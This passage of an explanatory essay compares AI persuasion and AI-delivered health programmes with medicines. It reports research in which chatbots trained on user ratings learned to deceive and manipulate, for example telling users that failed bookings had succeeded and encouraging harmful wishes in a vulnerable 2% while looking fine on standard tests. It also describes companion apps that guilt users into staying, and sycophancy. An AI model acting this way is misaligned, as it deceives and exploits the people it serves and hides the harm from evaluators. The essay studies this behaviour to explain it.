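Maya may also start a new job, hurt her knee or stop walking in winter, so what the app learned in June could be wrong by December. The app will adapt slowly if it keeps all its old data, but if it uses only the past 30 days, it will have at most 150 decisions to learn from. A doctor adjusting a dose also has few measurements, but she can rely on a known dose-response curve, whereas the app has no comparable rule for which way to change a prompt.

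### When the reward differs from the goal

The outcome that matters may come too late to guide learning. If the purpose of Maya's app is to prevent heart disease, its designers can't wait 20 years to find out whether Tuesday's prompt helped, so they have to reward a surrogate outcome, such as walking in the next half hour. But the app could earn that reward by getting Maya to take her evening walk at four o'clock instead of seven. It would appear to succeed every day while her total activity stayed the same.

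Commercial systems often learn from clicks, time spent or approval, which can differ from the user's interests in more harmful ways. Earlier work on recommender systems, the programs that choose which posts or videos people see, found that maximising positive feedback can create an incentive to influence users in harmful ways. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) cite this work in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* and test whether the same happens when a chatbot learns from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

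Other language models, rather than real people, played the users and rated the replies of a small chatbot, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which the researchers retrained repeatedly on the results. The table shows what happened in the four settings.

| Conversation | What simulated users rewarded | What the chatbot did after training |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | Encouraged the wish |
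| Booking a ticket | Not hearing that the booking had failed | Claimed success or discouraged the trip |
| Advice about a risky act | Enjoying the act in the short term | Left out the drawbacks |
| Politics | Agreement with their opinions | Agreed even with extreme views |

Harmful replies appeared within a few rounds of training, although the original chatbot had given almost none in most settings. The researchers found similar changes in Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

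In the therapy setting, Williams and colleagues then made most of the simulated users reward good advice and only 2% reward harmful encouragement. The chatbot came to encourage harm mainly among that 2% and behaved properly with everyone else. It targeted users far more precisely than anything in the trials of tailored messages, but the simulation made this easier because the vulnerable users responded very differently from the rest and their background descriptions contained clues that helped identify them. Real people may respond more similarly and give weaker clues. Williams and colleagues reply that the danger requires only that a small minority of real users reward harmful answers, which seems plausible. They also cite a study with human evaluators in which training on approval led models to mislead people about whether answers were correct.

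Harm confined to a few users is hard to detect. If a chatbot mistreats 2% of people, a test on 100 randomly chosen users has about a 13% chance of missing all of them. The retrained chatbots often scored no worse than before on standard tests of flattery and toxic language, and when only 2% of users were exploitable, their scores did not differ from those before retraining.

The safeguards helped only partly. Adding conventional safety training data did little to reduce the harm, even when it made up as much as 75% of the data, though it improved the chatbot's test scores. The researchers also used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting, this stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot began to talk users out of travelling instead.

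The experiments mostly rewarded the chatbot over one or two turns of conversation, so they provide evidence about winning immediate approval but not about steering someone over months. Williams and colleagues expect manipulation to become more effective as methods for learning from delayed rewards improve. When they rewarded the chatbot over up to ten turns, training became unstable and harmful behaviour didn't increase significantly.

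## Health programmes delivered by AI compared with medicines

A single prompt from Maya's app has a small effect that tends to fade, but a health programme can combine prompts with goals, lessons and coaching over many months. Some programmes also aim at the same outcomes as medicines, so researchers can compare the two in randomised trials. In the best of these trials, human coaches delivered the programme. Most trials of AI programmes have compared the software with a human coach or a waiting list rather than a medicine.

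### A lifestyle programme against metformin

The best-known comparison is the Diabetes Prevention Program, a trial at 27 American centres reported in *Reduction in the Incidence of Type 2 Diabetes with Lifestyle Intervention or Metformin* (Knowler, Barrett-Connor and colleagues, 2002). The researchers randomly assigned 3,234 adults with prediabetes (blood sugar above normal but too low for a diagnosis of diabetes) to metformin, a placebo or an intensive lifestyle programme, and followed them for 2.8 years on average.

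The programme's goals were to lose at least 7% of body weight and to do at least 150 minutes a week of activity such as brisk walking. A case manager taught each participant 16 one-to-one lessons over the first 24 weeks, and then usually met them once a month. People taking metformin or the placebo got written advice about diet and exercise, and a 20- to 30-minute session once a year.

| | Placebo | Metformin | Lifestyle programme |
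|---|---|---|---|
| Developed diabetes within three years | 28.9% | 21.7% | 14.4% |
| Number needed to treat | – | 13.9 | 6.9 |
| Approximate SMD | – | 0.21 | 0.49 |
| Average weight loss | 0.1 kg | 2.1 kg | 5.6 kg |
| Stomach and bowel symptoms (events per 100 people per year) | 30.7 | 77.8 | 12.9 |
| Muscle and joint symptoms (events per 100 people per year) | 21.1 | 20.0 | 24.1 |

After adjusting for how long each person took part, the programme cut new cases of diabetes by 58% and metformin cut them by 31%. When converted to SMDs by the method used for the government nudges, the programme's effect was more than twice as large as metformin's and slightly larger than that of the median medicine in Leucht and colleagues' review.

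The programme also worked more consistently across groups. It reduced new cases by 48% to 71% in every age group, whereas metformin's effect ranged from 44% among people under 45 to 11% among those aged 60 or over. Metformin did about as well as the programme among the heaviest participants but had almost no effect among the lightest. The trial was too small to measure the effect in each subgroup precisely, but metformin's effect varied with weight by more than chance would easily produce.

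The programme did better than metformin even though people followed it less faithfully. At their most recent visit, only 38% of participants had met the goal of keeping off 7% of their weight, and 58% had logged enough exercise to meet the activity goal. In the metformin group, 72% took at least four-fifths of their tablets.

The gap between the lifestyle programme and metformin narrowed later. *Pharmacological approaches to the prevention of type 2 diabetes mellitus*, a review, reports that the lifestyle group had 34% fewer new cases of diabetes than the placebo group after 10 years and 27% fewer after 15, while the metformin group had 18% fewer both times. *Long-term effects and effect heterogeneity of lifestyle and metformin interventions* (Knowler, Doherty and colleagues, 2025) found reductions of 24% for lifestyle and 17% for metformin after about 21 years. The researchers offered everyone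 lifestyle classes once the original trial ended, so these long-term figures don't compare a programme with no programme. According to *Emerging uncertainty on the anti-aging potential of metformin*, new cases then appeared at similar rates in all three groups, so most of the benefit dates from the first few years. Much of the benefit was a delay in developing diabetes, with the median time without it 3.5 years longer in the lifestyle group and 2.5 years longer in the metformin group than in the placebo group.

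Diabetes matters partly because it leads to other illnesses, and the groups differed less in those. The American College of Cardiology's *21-Year DPP Follow-Up* (2026) describes an analysis of 1,173 of the participants. In the lifestyle group, 82% had at least two chronic conditions, compared with 85% in the metformin group and 87% in the placebo group.

Other lifestyle programmes have done less well against drugs. The same review of prevention trials lists an Indian study of 531 people in which lifestyle change reduced new cases by 28.5% and metformin by 26.4%, and combining them gave no further reduction. In a Chinese trial, 8.2% of the lifestyle group developed diabetes each year, compared with 4.1% on metformin and 11.6% of the control group. *Comparing the effectiveness of metformin with lifestyle modification* pooled the randomised trials and found about 25% fewer cases with lifestyle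 programmes than with metformin (95% confidence interval 8% to 40%). But this average covers very different programmes. A "lifestyle programme" can mean anything from brief advice to 16 private lessons, whereas a metformin tablet is much the same everywhere.

### Where the two are close, and where drugs do better

Psychotherapy and drugs have similar effects on depression and anxiety. In 2013 Pim Cuijpers and colleagues pooled 67 trials that compared psychotherapy with antidepressants. The average difference in symptoms at the end of treatment was 0.02 standard deviations, too small to matter. Antidepressants themselves beat a placebo by only a modest margin, so a treatment can match them without having a large effect.

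For weight loss, the newest drugs work far better than advice. Semaglutide imitates GLP-1, a hormone that reduces appetite. In the STEP 1 trial, published in 2021, people taking it lost an average of 14.9% of their body weight in 68 weeks, while people on a placebo lost 2.4%. Both groups had lifestyle counselling. The Diabetes Prevention Program, which provided much more intensive counselling, produced an average loss of only about 6%. Semaglutide probably works better because it weakens the hunger that dieters otherwise have to resist at every meal.

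### An AI coach against a human coach

Developers sometimes call software that prevents or treats an illness a **digital therapeutic**. One example is Sweetch, a phone app that comes with a digital scale and coaches people with prediabetes without human involvement. In *An AI-Powered Lifestyle Intervention vs Human Coaching in the Diabetes Prevention Program*, Mathioudakis, Lalani and colleagues (2025) randomly referred 368 adults with prediabetes to one of two year-long programmes, either Sweetch or one led remotely by human coaches.

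To succeed, participants had to keep their HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over recent months, below the level for diabetes and meet one of three targets: losing 5% of their weight, losing 4% while exercising for 150 minutes a week, or lowering their HbA1c by 0.2 percentage points. The table combines the trial's results with completion rates from *AI-Driven Lifestyle Interventions for Reducing Diabetes Risk* (Ekwunife, Nauta and colleagues, 2026) and waiting times and preferences from *AI-led Diabetes Prevention Programme Proves Unsatisfying for Patients* (EMJ).

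| | AI-led programme | Human-led programme |
|---|---|---|
| Started the programme | 93.4% | 82.7% |
| Typical wait before starting | 11 days | 26 days |
| Completed the programme | 63.9% | 50.3% |
| Succeeded at 12 months | 31.7% | 31.9% |
| Would have preferred the other kind of coach | 46.5% | 31.5% |

Mathioudakis and colleagues decided in advance to call AI "non-inferior" if the data ruled out a success rate 15 percentage points below that of the human coaches. AI met this standard easily, since the data ruled out a deficit of more than 8.2 points. But a deficit of 8.2 points would be about a quarter of the human coaches' success rate, so the two programmes may be less similar than their success rates of 31.7% and 31.9% suggest.

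A lifestyle programme beat metformin in the 2002 trial, and an AI coach matched human coaching in the 2025 trial. That doesn't mean an AI coach would beat metformin, because the human coaching in 2025 was probably less effective than the coaching in 2002. The 2002 participants had private lessons, whereas EMJ describes the later human-led programme as group sessions by videoconference, and only half of the people referred to it finished. In 2002, 38% of the lifestyle group had lost at least 7% of their weight at their latest visit. In 2025, fewer than 32% of either group met the target, although losing 5% would usually have been enough.

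The 2025 trial also had no untreated group, so it can't show how many people would have succeeded without a coach, though some probably would have. *Artificial intelligence in prediabetes care*, a review, describes a trial of Alive-PD, an older automated programme that set weekly goals and gave feedback by email, web and phone. Over six months, HbA1c fell by an average of 0.26 percentage points with the programme and 0.18 points with usual care. The programme helped, and had a clearer effect on fasting blood sugar, but the average fall in HbA1c with usual care was close to the 0.2 points that could count as success in the Sweetch trial.

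Other evidence on AI coaching for diabetes prevention is weak. Ekwunife and colleagues found 11 studies of AI programmes, ten of which tested commercial products. Only the Sweetch trial was randomised. The only other study with a comparison group, in rural India, found that messages personalised by AI were no better than fixed messages at changing weight for height or physical activity.

Sweetch's maker also updated the app during the trial, adding photo-based meal tracking and a library of lessons. Participants therefore didn't all use the same version, according to Lalani, Siew and colleagues (2026) in *User Engagement and Feature Preferences in an AI-Powered mHealth Intervention*.

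### Chatbots that treat depression and anxiety

Therabot, a chatbot from Dartmouth College, uses generative AI to hold open-ended conversations that draw on established psychotherapy. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz et al., 2025) used advertisements on Meta's platforms to recruit 210 adults with major depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. About half could use Therabot straight away, with daily prompts for four weeks, and the others went on a waiting list.

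Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) reports that Therabot reduced all three kinds of symptoms more than waiting did. Participants trusted it about as much as they would a human therapist, according to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025).

The most widely repeated figure, from Landes's *Therabot Trial Demonstrates Promising Mental Health Benefits in First AI Therapy Study*, is a reduction in depressive symptoms of up to 51%. This does not show that the programme works better than a drug. Scores also fell by half in the sertraline example, and most of that fall would have happened on a placebo.

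A waiting list is also easier to beat than a placebo. People who take a dummy tablet expect to get better, see a doctor regularly and feel that someone is looking after them. People on a waiting list get none of this, and some may put off seeking other help until their turn comes. Suppose, as an invented example, that over two months depression scores fall by 3 points on a waiting list, 8 on a placebo, 10 on a drug and 6 with a chatbot. The chatbot's measured benefit would be 3 points and the drug's only 2, even though patients improved much more on the drug. The same problem affects any comparison between a chatbot's advantage over a waiting list and a drug's advantage over a placebo.

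Pooling the chatbot trials doesn't remove this difficulty. *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions*, a 2026 meta-analysis, combined 11 trials with 2,220 people. The average benefit was 0.46 standard deviations, about the same as for a typical psychiatric drug, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a benefit of 1.02 to a harm of 0.10. The reported p-value of 0.01 conflicts with an interval that includes zero, probably because the interval comes from a more cautious method. Results varied so much between trials that the effect in a new, similar setting could plausibly lie anywhere from a benefit of 1.50 to a harm of 0.58.

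A larger set of trials gives a smaller but more precise estimate. *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions*, an overview of earlier reviews, cites an analysis of 18 trials with 3,477 people. Chatbots reduced depression by 0.26 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.17 to 0.34) and anxiety by 0.19. The effect on depression is almost the same as paroxetine's (0.24), but paroxetine was compared with a placebo, while the comparison groups in the chatbot trials included waiting lists in five trials, books in four and no treatment in two. No trial compared a chatbot with a drug. Most of the trials lasted between two and eight weeks.

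### What makes these programmes work

Health programmes rely much less on argument than the AI conversations about politics did. People who join one usually already accept that they should exercise or eat differently, but they need help doing it. Several parts of a programme could provide that help.

- **Goals** turn a vague wish into something a person can succeed or fail at. If Maya wants to "get fitter", almost any week can count as a success. If she aims for 150 minutes of walking a week, she needs five half-hour walks.
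- **Self-monitoring** shows her how she is doing. People misjudge how much they eat and walk, and a scale or step counter makes this harder.
- **Feedback** compares the record with the goal and suggests what to change. If Maya has walked for only 60 minutes by Friday, the app can propose a longer walk on Saturday or a lower target for next week.
- **Practice** gives her a chance to find out what goes wrong and try again. A patient with depression might plan one pleasant activity for each day, notice which plans fail and learn to make better ones.
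- **Accountability** means that Maya expects someone to ask how the week went. A coach she likes can make her reluctant to report that she did nothing.

The trials don't show how much each part of a programme contributes. The Diabetes Prevention Program tested its whole package, so Knowler and colleagues couldn't separate the effects of diet, exercise and weight loss, let alone those of goals and coaching. According to National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, Heinz and colleagues suggested that Therabot worked because it was based on proven therapies, was always available and conversed in a natural, personalised way. But their trial compared Therabot with a waiting list, so it couldn't test any of these explanations.

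Lalani and colleagues asked 128 Sweetch users which features had helped them reach their goals. Half credited the digital scale, and almost as many credited weight tracking (47%) and activity tracking (45%). Only 29% thought the push notifications had helped, slightly fewer than the 30% who disagreed. The notifications were the main part of the app that used AI. A reinforcement learning system chose them using each person's location, calendar, movements and past responses. These ratings raise the possibility that Sweetch matched human coaches mainly because it made tracking easy, which wouldn't require much AI. They don't prove that the notifications failed, because people can't always tell what has influenced them.

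Participants who used the app more had better results, a pattern much like a dose-response relationship. Participants opened it on a median of 98 days out of about 330. The odds of success were 2.6 times as high among the third who used it most as among the third who used it least. However, nobody randomly assigned people to use the app more. The most frequent users may have been more determined from the start, and Lalani and colleagues point out that people who lost weight early may have kept opening the app because it showed their progress. Heavier participants, who stood to benefit more, used it less.

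The app may have lacked the accountability that a human coach provides. EMJ reports that human coaching scored higher on every aspect of acceptability, with the largest gap in overall satisfaction, and that participants seemed to value the motivation from live discussion with others. Sweetch didn't hold conversations or act like a coach, so a system that did might close some of the gap, though it is less clear whether people would mind disappointing a machine.

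### Assisted change and imposed change

Almost everyone in these trials had volunteered to change. Diabetes prevention participants agreed to months of lessons or tablets, and Therabot's users had answered an advertisement, presumably because they wanted to feel better. Randomisation doesn't make these volunteers like people who never applied.

Only a small minority of people volunteer. *The Diabetes Prevention Program*, a paper on how the trial recruited its participants, reports that researchers contacted 158,177 adults, found 79,190 potentially eligible and enrolled 3,234. Many of the others had blood sugar levels that ruled them out, so these figures don't measure willingness to take part. Lalani and colleagues give a better indication from ordinary practice, noting that fewer than 1% of eligible American adults take part in a diabetes prevention programme, even though digital versions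 are available.

This low uptake limits what the programmes achieve. Among 10,000 people with the same risk as the trial's participants, about 2,890 would develop diabetes within three years. If 1% of them joined a programme as effective as the one in 2002, the programme would prevent 14 or 15 cases. Metformin is half as effective, but if 10% of the same people took it, it would prevent about 72.

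The trials therefore provide good evidence for **assisted change**, in which a system helps people do something they have chosen, but almost none for **imposed change**, in which it gets people to do something they don't want to do. Suppose Maya's employer puts her walking app on the phone of a colleague who hates walking. He doesn't share the goal, leaves the scale in its box and ignores the feedback. Of the five parts of the programme, only accountability could still influence him, and only if the employer can punish him for not walking. The app would then work by coercion, which depends more on the employer's power over him than on AI.

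A patient has to agree to take metformin, but once she has swallowed it, the drug acts on her liver whether or not she cares about her blood sugar. A lifestyle programme needs her cooperation again at each meal and each time she is meant to exercise. The programme can still have the larger average effect, as it did in 2002, but only among people who keep cooperating.

The two kinds of change aren't always distinct. Many people who join a programme have mixed feelings about it, and a good coach may strengthen their desire to change. An AI might also persuade some reluctant people to enrol, as the chatbot in China seems to have done with parents who were willing to vaccinate their daughters but hadn't booked.

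A system that people welcome for one purpose could also influence them for another. Someone who trusts an app to help her lose weight may put up little resistance when it recommends a particular meal replacement, like the shoppers who accepted sponsored books.

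## How long the effects last and what repeated exposure does

People may use a health app for a year, but most experiments on AI persuasion measure an opinion or an action within minutes of a single conversation. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, notes that long follow-ups are rare. An effect can also "last" in several senses, and medicines provide a comparison for each.

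**Persistence** is how much of an effect remains after one exposure. After a conversation changes someone's mind, friends, newspapers and politicians who argue the other way may gradually change it back. Persuasion differs in this respect from a course of antibiotics, after which a patient can stay well because the bacteria are gone.

**Accumulation** is the build-up of an effect over repeated exposures. When a patient takes a drug every day, some of yesterday's dose may still be in her body when she swallows today's. If a share *r* of the effect remains when the next dose arrives, and every dose adds the same amount, the effect rises towards a limit:

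largest effect = effect of one dose / (1 − *r*)

Suppose a conversation moves an opinion by 10 points and 40% of the effect remains a month later. With one conversation a month, the total effect straight after each one would be 10, 14, then 15.6 points, rising towards a limit of 16.7. But while every tablet of a drug contains the same ingredient, a second conversation might add less than the first because it repeats the same arguments, or more because the person has come to trust the chatbot.

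**Dependence** means that a person comes to need continued use. People who take opioids for a long time often get less from the same dose and feel ill when they stop. Someone might also enjoy a chatbot less over time but still miss it when they stop using it. However, opioid withdrawal is a physical reaction, while missing a chatbot may be closer to missing a friend. A treatment can also work only while it continues without causing dependence, as when a patient's blood pressure rises after she stops taking her tablets but she doesn't crave them.

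### What remains months after a conversation

In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues re-surveyed people from their contest between AI and human experts, five to ten months after the conversations. Among the 2,782 who rated the policies again, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9). The AI's remaining effect was only slightly larger than the immediate effect of an average campaign advertisement in 2016.

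Earlier studies followed people for less time and found that more of the effect lasted. In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect on political opinions remained after a month. Costello, Pennycook and Rand originally reported that the reduction in conspiracy beliefs in their study had not faded after two months.

| What the AI tried to change | Time since the conversation | Share of the effect remaining |
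|---|---|---|
| Opinions on British policies (2025) | 1 month | 36% to 42% |
| Belief in a conspiracy theory | 2 months | All of it, as far as the researchers could tell |
| Donations to Save the Children | About 4.5 months | Too little to detect |
| Opinions on British policies (2026) | 5 to 10 months | 14% |

The two results on British policies don't fit a constant proportional rate of decay, which is how many drugs leave the blood. If 40% of a persuasive effect survived each month, only about 0.01% would be left after ten months, far less than the 14% measured. Perhaps fading slows after the first few weeks. The average may also combine people who forgot the conversation with a few who changed their minds for good. It would be 14% if one participant in seven kept the whole change and the others returned to their old opinions.

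The topic probably explains part of why the effects last longer for conspiracy theories than for policies. Someone who stops believing a conspiracy theory will meet few good arguments for returning to it, whereas someone who changes her mind about a government policy will keep hearing decent arguments against her new opinion. She may also have had no firm view of the policy before, in which case her rating depended heavily on what she had just read.

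Studies with shorter follow-ups suggest that effects on other subjects also last beyond the session. *Durable attitude change using active processing* (2025), a University of Waterloo thesis, tested conversations with GPT-3.5 about free trade and legal markets for kidneys. Most of the changes in opinion remained after a week. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports effects on moral judgements 14 to 16 days later.

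The two follow-ups also measured different things. The one on policies asked people to repeat a rating, which involved no money. The one on donations gave them another £1 bonus and a new decision about donating. The AI's lead over the canvassers fell from 14.7 pence to 1.4 pence, with a confidence interval from −2.2 to 5.0. If the lead had faded as much as the AI's effect on opinions, about 2 pence would have remained, which is well within that interval. The result therefore doesn't show that effects on actions fade faster than effects on opinions. They might, since Hackenburg and colleagues found in the petition experiments that the two kinds of effect didn't reliably change together.

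**Dropout** can distort any follow-up. Suppose that 30 of every 100 participants keep their new opinion and 70 lose it. If everyone who kept it answers the later survey but only half of the others do, 46% of respondents will have kept the new opinion, and the effect will look more durable than it is.

In the 2026 follow-up, people who had talked to AI were about as likely to return as people who had talked to humans, and AI's lead remained after the researchers corrected for dropout. The immediate effect among those who returned (12.9 points) was close to the 13.9 points in the first two studies, so they don't seem to have been unusually easy to persuade. However, Hackenburg and colleagues did not preregister the follow-up.

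The data don't show AI's persuasive effects fading faster than those of humans. AI kept 14% of its effect and humans 5%, but both estimates are imprecise, and either could plausibly be as high as about 26%. There was some reason to expect AI's effects to fade faster, because its long, rapid replies leave people less time to think of objections, and opinions that people form without much scrutiny tend to be less durable.

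### Whether repeated conversations add up

If each conversation leaves a small lasting effect, regular conversations might add up to a large one. *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 770 Italian adults talked to the same AI model about the same subject once a week for four weeks in spring 2025. The subject was climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about mathematics. After each session, participants rated how convinced they still were of their initial arguments and how much the conversation had changed their opinion.

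In *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) report that participants' convictions showed "longitudinal inertia", meaning that people tended to stay near their starting positions. This is some evidence against effects building up steadily with repeated exposure, but the study wasn't a strong test of that. The researchers told the models to point out fallacies in participants' arguments, not to win them over to a particular position, and gave participants cards suggesting ways to challenge the AI. Everyone talked to an AI, so there was no untreated group. Only 29% of the people who registered completed the study and passed its quality checks, and those who found the conversations unpleasant or unsettling may have been more likely to leave.

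More use doesn't necessarily mean more persuasion, but it might have other effects. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which researchers at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal, non-personal or freely chosen topics.

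People who used the chatbot for longer each day were lonelier at the end, spent less time with other people, and were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. Heavier use may not have caused these differences, though they resemble a dose-response relationship. Participants, like the users of the Sweetch app, chose how long to use the chatbot, from an average of 1 minute a day to nearly 28, so growing loneliness may have led to heavier use. Fang and colleagues also had no group without a chatbot, so they couldn't tell whether the chatbot or something else, such as the time of year, caused the small overall fall in loneliness.

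In the randomised comparison of voice and text, people who used voice showed less dependence after adjustment for time spent. But voice also increased the time spent, from 4.4 minutes a day with text to 6.2 with the expressive voice. Adjusting for time leaves out any harm that voice causes by keeping people talking, so the result doesn't show the full effect of giving someone a voice chatbot.

### A dose-response curve for warmth

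The clearest dose-response curve comes from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). The researchers added a fixed pattern of numbers, called a steering vector, to an AI model's internal calculations to vary how strongly it behaved as if it wanted a personal relationship. A multiplier set the strength, from −1 (cold and formal) through 0 (unchanged) to 1 (very warm, with displays of emotion and claims of personal experience). This controlled the dose more precisely than written instructions would have.

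Researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five strengths for four weeks. Participants had a five- to ten-minute conversation every weekday. The table compares the warm versions with the cold ones on scales from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Difference between warm and cold (points) | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | 7.4 | The gap shrank from 11 to 4 |
| Feeling connected and understood | 10.3 | The gap shrank |
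| Sadness when the conversations ended | 6.0 | The gap grew |
| Intention to seek AI companionship | 5.8 | Measured only at the start and end |

Most of these effects were largest at a strength of about 0.5 and smaller at 1, whereas a drug's effect usually levels off at high doses. The decline was perhaps because people found extreme warmth from a machine unsettling. A company therefore couldn't increase users' attachment indefinitely by making its chatbot warmer. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was at about 0.28 on the same scale, so many chatbots may already be fairly close to the most effective strength.

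Participants enjoyed the chatbot less over time but grew sadder about parting from it. This resembles drug dependence, in which people can want something more while liking it less. But the sadness increased mainly in the last week, so it may have been a reaction to the approaching loss of the chatbot rather than a gradual build-up. When participants had the chance to spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI, 44% did. Overall, they weren't detectably more likely to do so with the warm versions than with the cold ones.

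Kirk and colleagues also described 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency, because they missed the AI more while liking it less. About a quarter would fall into this group if ratings of sadness and liking rose and fell at random, so the share alone is not alarming. Comparing versions of the AI gives better evidence. One more person showed the pattern for every 23 who talked to a warm AI instead of a cold one, and one more for every 11 who had warm conversations about personal matters instead of cold ones about politics. These are "numbers needed to harm", the counterpart of the number needed to treat, although the pattern is far milder than an addiction.

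To study the effect of exposure, the researchers ran a separate trial in which 1,506 people had only one conversation and returned a month later. In this group, a warm AI had no detectable effect on intentions to seek AI companionship (1.3 points) or on the belief that AI is conscious (0.9 points). Among people who used a warm AI regularly for a month, the effects were 5.8 and 4.9 points.

Repetition may well explain the difference, but the researchers didn't randomly assign people between the two trials. The groups also differed in how recently they had talked to the AI, since one had just finished a month of conversations and the other had had a single conversation a month earlier. Two amounts of exposure are also too few to show the shape of the curve relating exposure to effect. None of these studies randomly assigned people to different numbers of conversations on the same subject, such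 as one, four or sixteen, so we don't yet have real numbers to put in the formula for accumulation.

### Influence through a relationship

Companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai offer users a simulated friend or partner. If people feel they have a relationship with a chatbot, it can influence them without presenting any evidence, for instance by making them feel guilty. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how six popular apps respond when users try to end a chat. GPT-4o played the user in short chats and sent each app 200 goodbye messages.

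Five of the apps replied with emotional manipulation in an average of 37.4% of cases, with rates from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. Some replies suggested the user was leaving too soon or hurting the chatbot, while others hinted at something the user would miss. The sixth app, Flourish, which promotes wellbeing, produced no manipulative replies, so companion chatbots don't have to behave this way.

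The researchers then tested the tactics on 1,161 American adults, who chatted with a companion for 15 minutes before sending a goodbye message. After a neutral reply, people stayed for another 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages on average. When the chatbot replied that it wanted to say one more thing, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.60 messages.

The standardised effect on messages was 1.31, nearly as large as that of proton pump inhibitors on reflux disease, but the tactic kept participants only 82 seconds longer. It may have worked partly because the researchers chose when participants would leave, so they had no particular reason to go just then.

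Most participants who kept writing after a manipulative reply still wanted to leave. In about three-quarters of 250 such conversations, they said so again. Many seemed to be answering out of politeness, and the researchers found no sign that people stayed longer because they were enjoying the conversation. In a later experiment, the same tactics made people more likely to say they would stop using the app. A company that judged the tactics by the length of a single session could therefore adopt them and lose customers.

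Staying longer in an app is a change in behaviour, but a very different one from acting differently after closing it. De Freitas and colleagues measured only the extra time and messages. Warm chatbots increased people's intention to seek AI companionship, but that is also demand for more of the same kind of product. In the month-long trial, Kirk and colleagues found no effect of warmth on a combined measure of depression, anxiety and wellbeing (0.00 standard deviations, confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05). They also detected no effect on loneliness and social connection. People in the MIT and OpenAI trial who used the chatbot more also socialised less, but socialising less could be a cause of their heavier use.

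**Sycophancy**, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and agree with them whether or not they are right, could have more influence on life outside the app. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), by Myra Cheng and colleagues, reports two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who talked to a sycophantic version became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again.

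People apologise away from the screen, so these experiments come closer to measuring changes in behaviour outside the chat. But willingness to apologise is only an intention, and the vaccine trials showed that a change in intention can tell us little about action. Sycophancy is also a poor way to steer people towards a chosen goal, because it mainly strengthens what they already think. A sycophantic AI would presumably encourage a user who believed he was at fault to apologise.

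*The AI's Poker Face* (2026), an experiment with spoken conversations, found that AI models changed people's opinions even when nobody had instructed them to persuade. The size and direction of the change depended on the stance involved.

Developers may encourage both warmth and sycophancy by training models on people's ratings of single conversations. The warm AI's advantage in engagement shrank with use, so developers who rely on first impressions would overestimate how much people will enjoy a warm chatbot after a month.

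### Average effects and severe cases

Families have sued AI companies after the deaths of young users, and there are reports of other users having mental health crises. These cases are compatible with the trials, in which average effects on mental health were close to zero, because an average can be close to zero even if a few people suffer serious harm. If a chatbot worsened the mental health of one user in 1,000 by two standard deviations, the average would change by only 0.002 standard deviations, far too little for Kirk and colleagues to detect. Their trial, in which researchers monitored participants' welfare, would have included about two such people, whereas a service with 100 million users would have 100,000.

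Medicines have the same problem. Trials are usually too small to reveal rare side effects, so regulators keep collecting reports from doctors and patients after approving a drug. These reports can draw attention to a danger but rarely show how common it is, or even whether the drug caused it. Similarly, a person in crisis may have turned to a chatbot because of the crisis. A transcript could show that the chatbot encouraged him to harm himself, but to estimate how often chatbots make such crises more likely, researchers would also need to know what happened to similar people who didn't use one.

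## Whether much stronger influence is possible

Experiments on today's models can't show how much influence later ones will have. In October 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that he expected AI to be capable of "superhuman persuasion" well before it had superhuman general intelligence (Lee, *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop*, 2023).

In a narrow sense, superhuman persuasion already exists, since AI beat expert humans by 4 to 6 points out of 100 in typed conversations with strangers. But people who worry about it usually mean that an AI might get people to devote their lives to causes they would otherwise have rejected, as a few religious and political leaders have done with some of their followers. In the most extreme version, it could make anyone do anything. A lead of a few points over a debating champion is weak evidence that either is possible.

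The argument that AI could go far beyond its present effects needs four claims to be true:

- What people do depends on what they see, hear and read, and an AI can supply much of that.
- More capable systems will find inputs with stronger effects.
- These systems will have enough contact with people to use them.
- People and rival persuaders won't adapt enough to cancel the effect.

In *Artificial Influence*, Burtell and Woodside defend much of this argument and warn that highly persuasive AI could contribute to people losing control of their own future. The economist Tyler Cowen is less worried. In *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), an episode of his podcast Conversations with Tyler, he told Altman that, as a professor, he finds people "pretty hard to persuade".

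### Whether the right words exist

In the same interview, Altman recalled someone warning him that nobody is immune to propaganda, and that people who think they are haven't met the kind that would work on them. On this view, a capable enough AI system will find a way to influence anyone.

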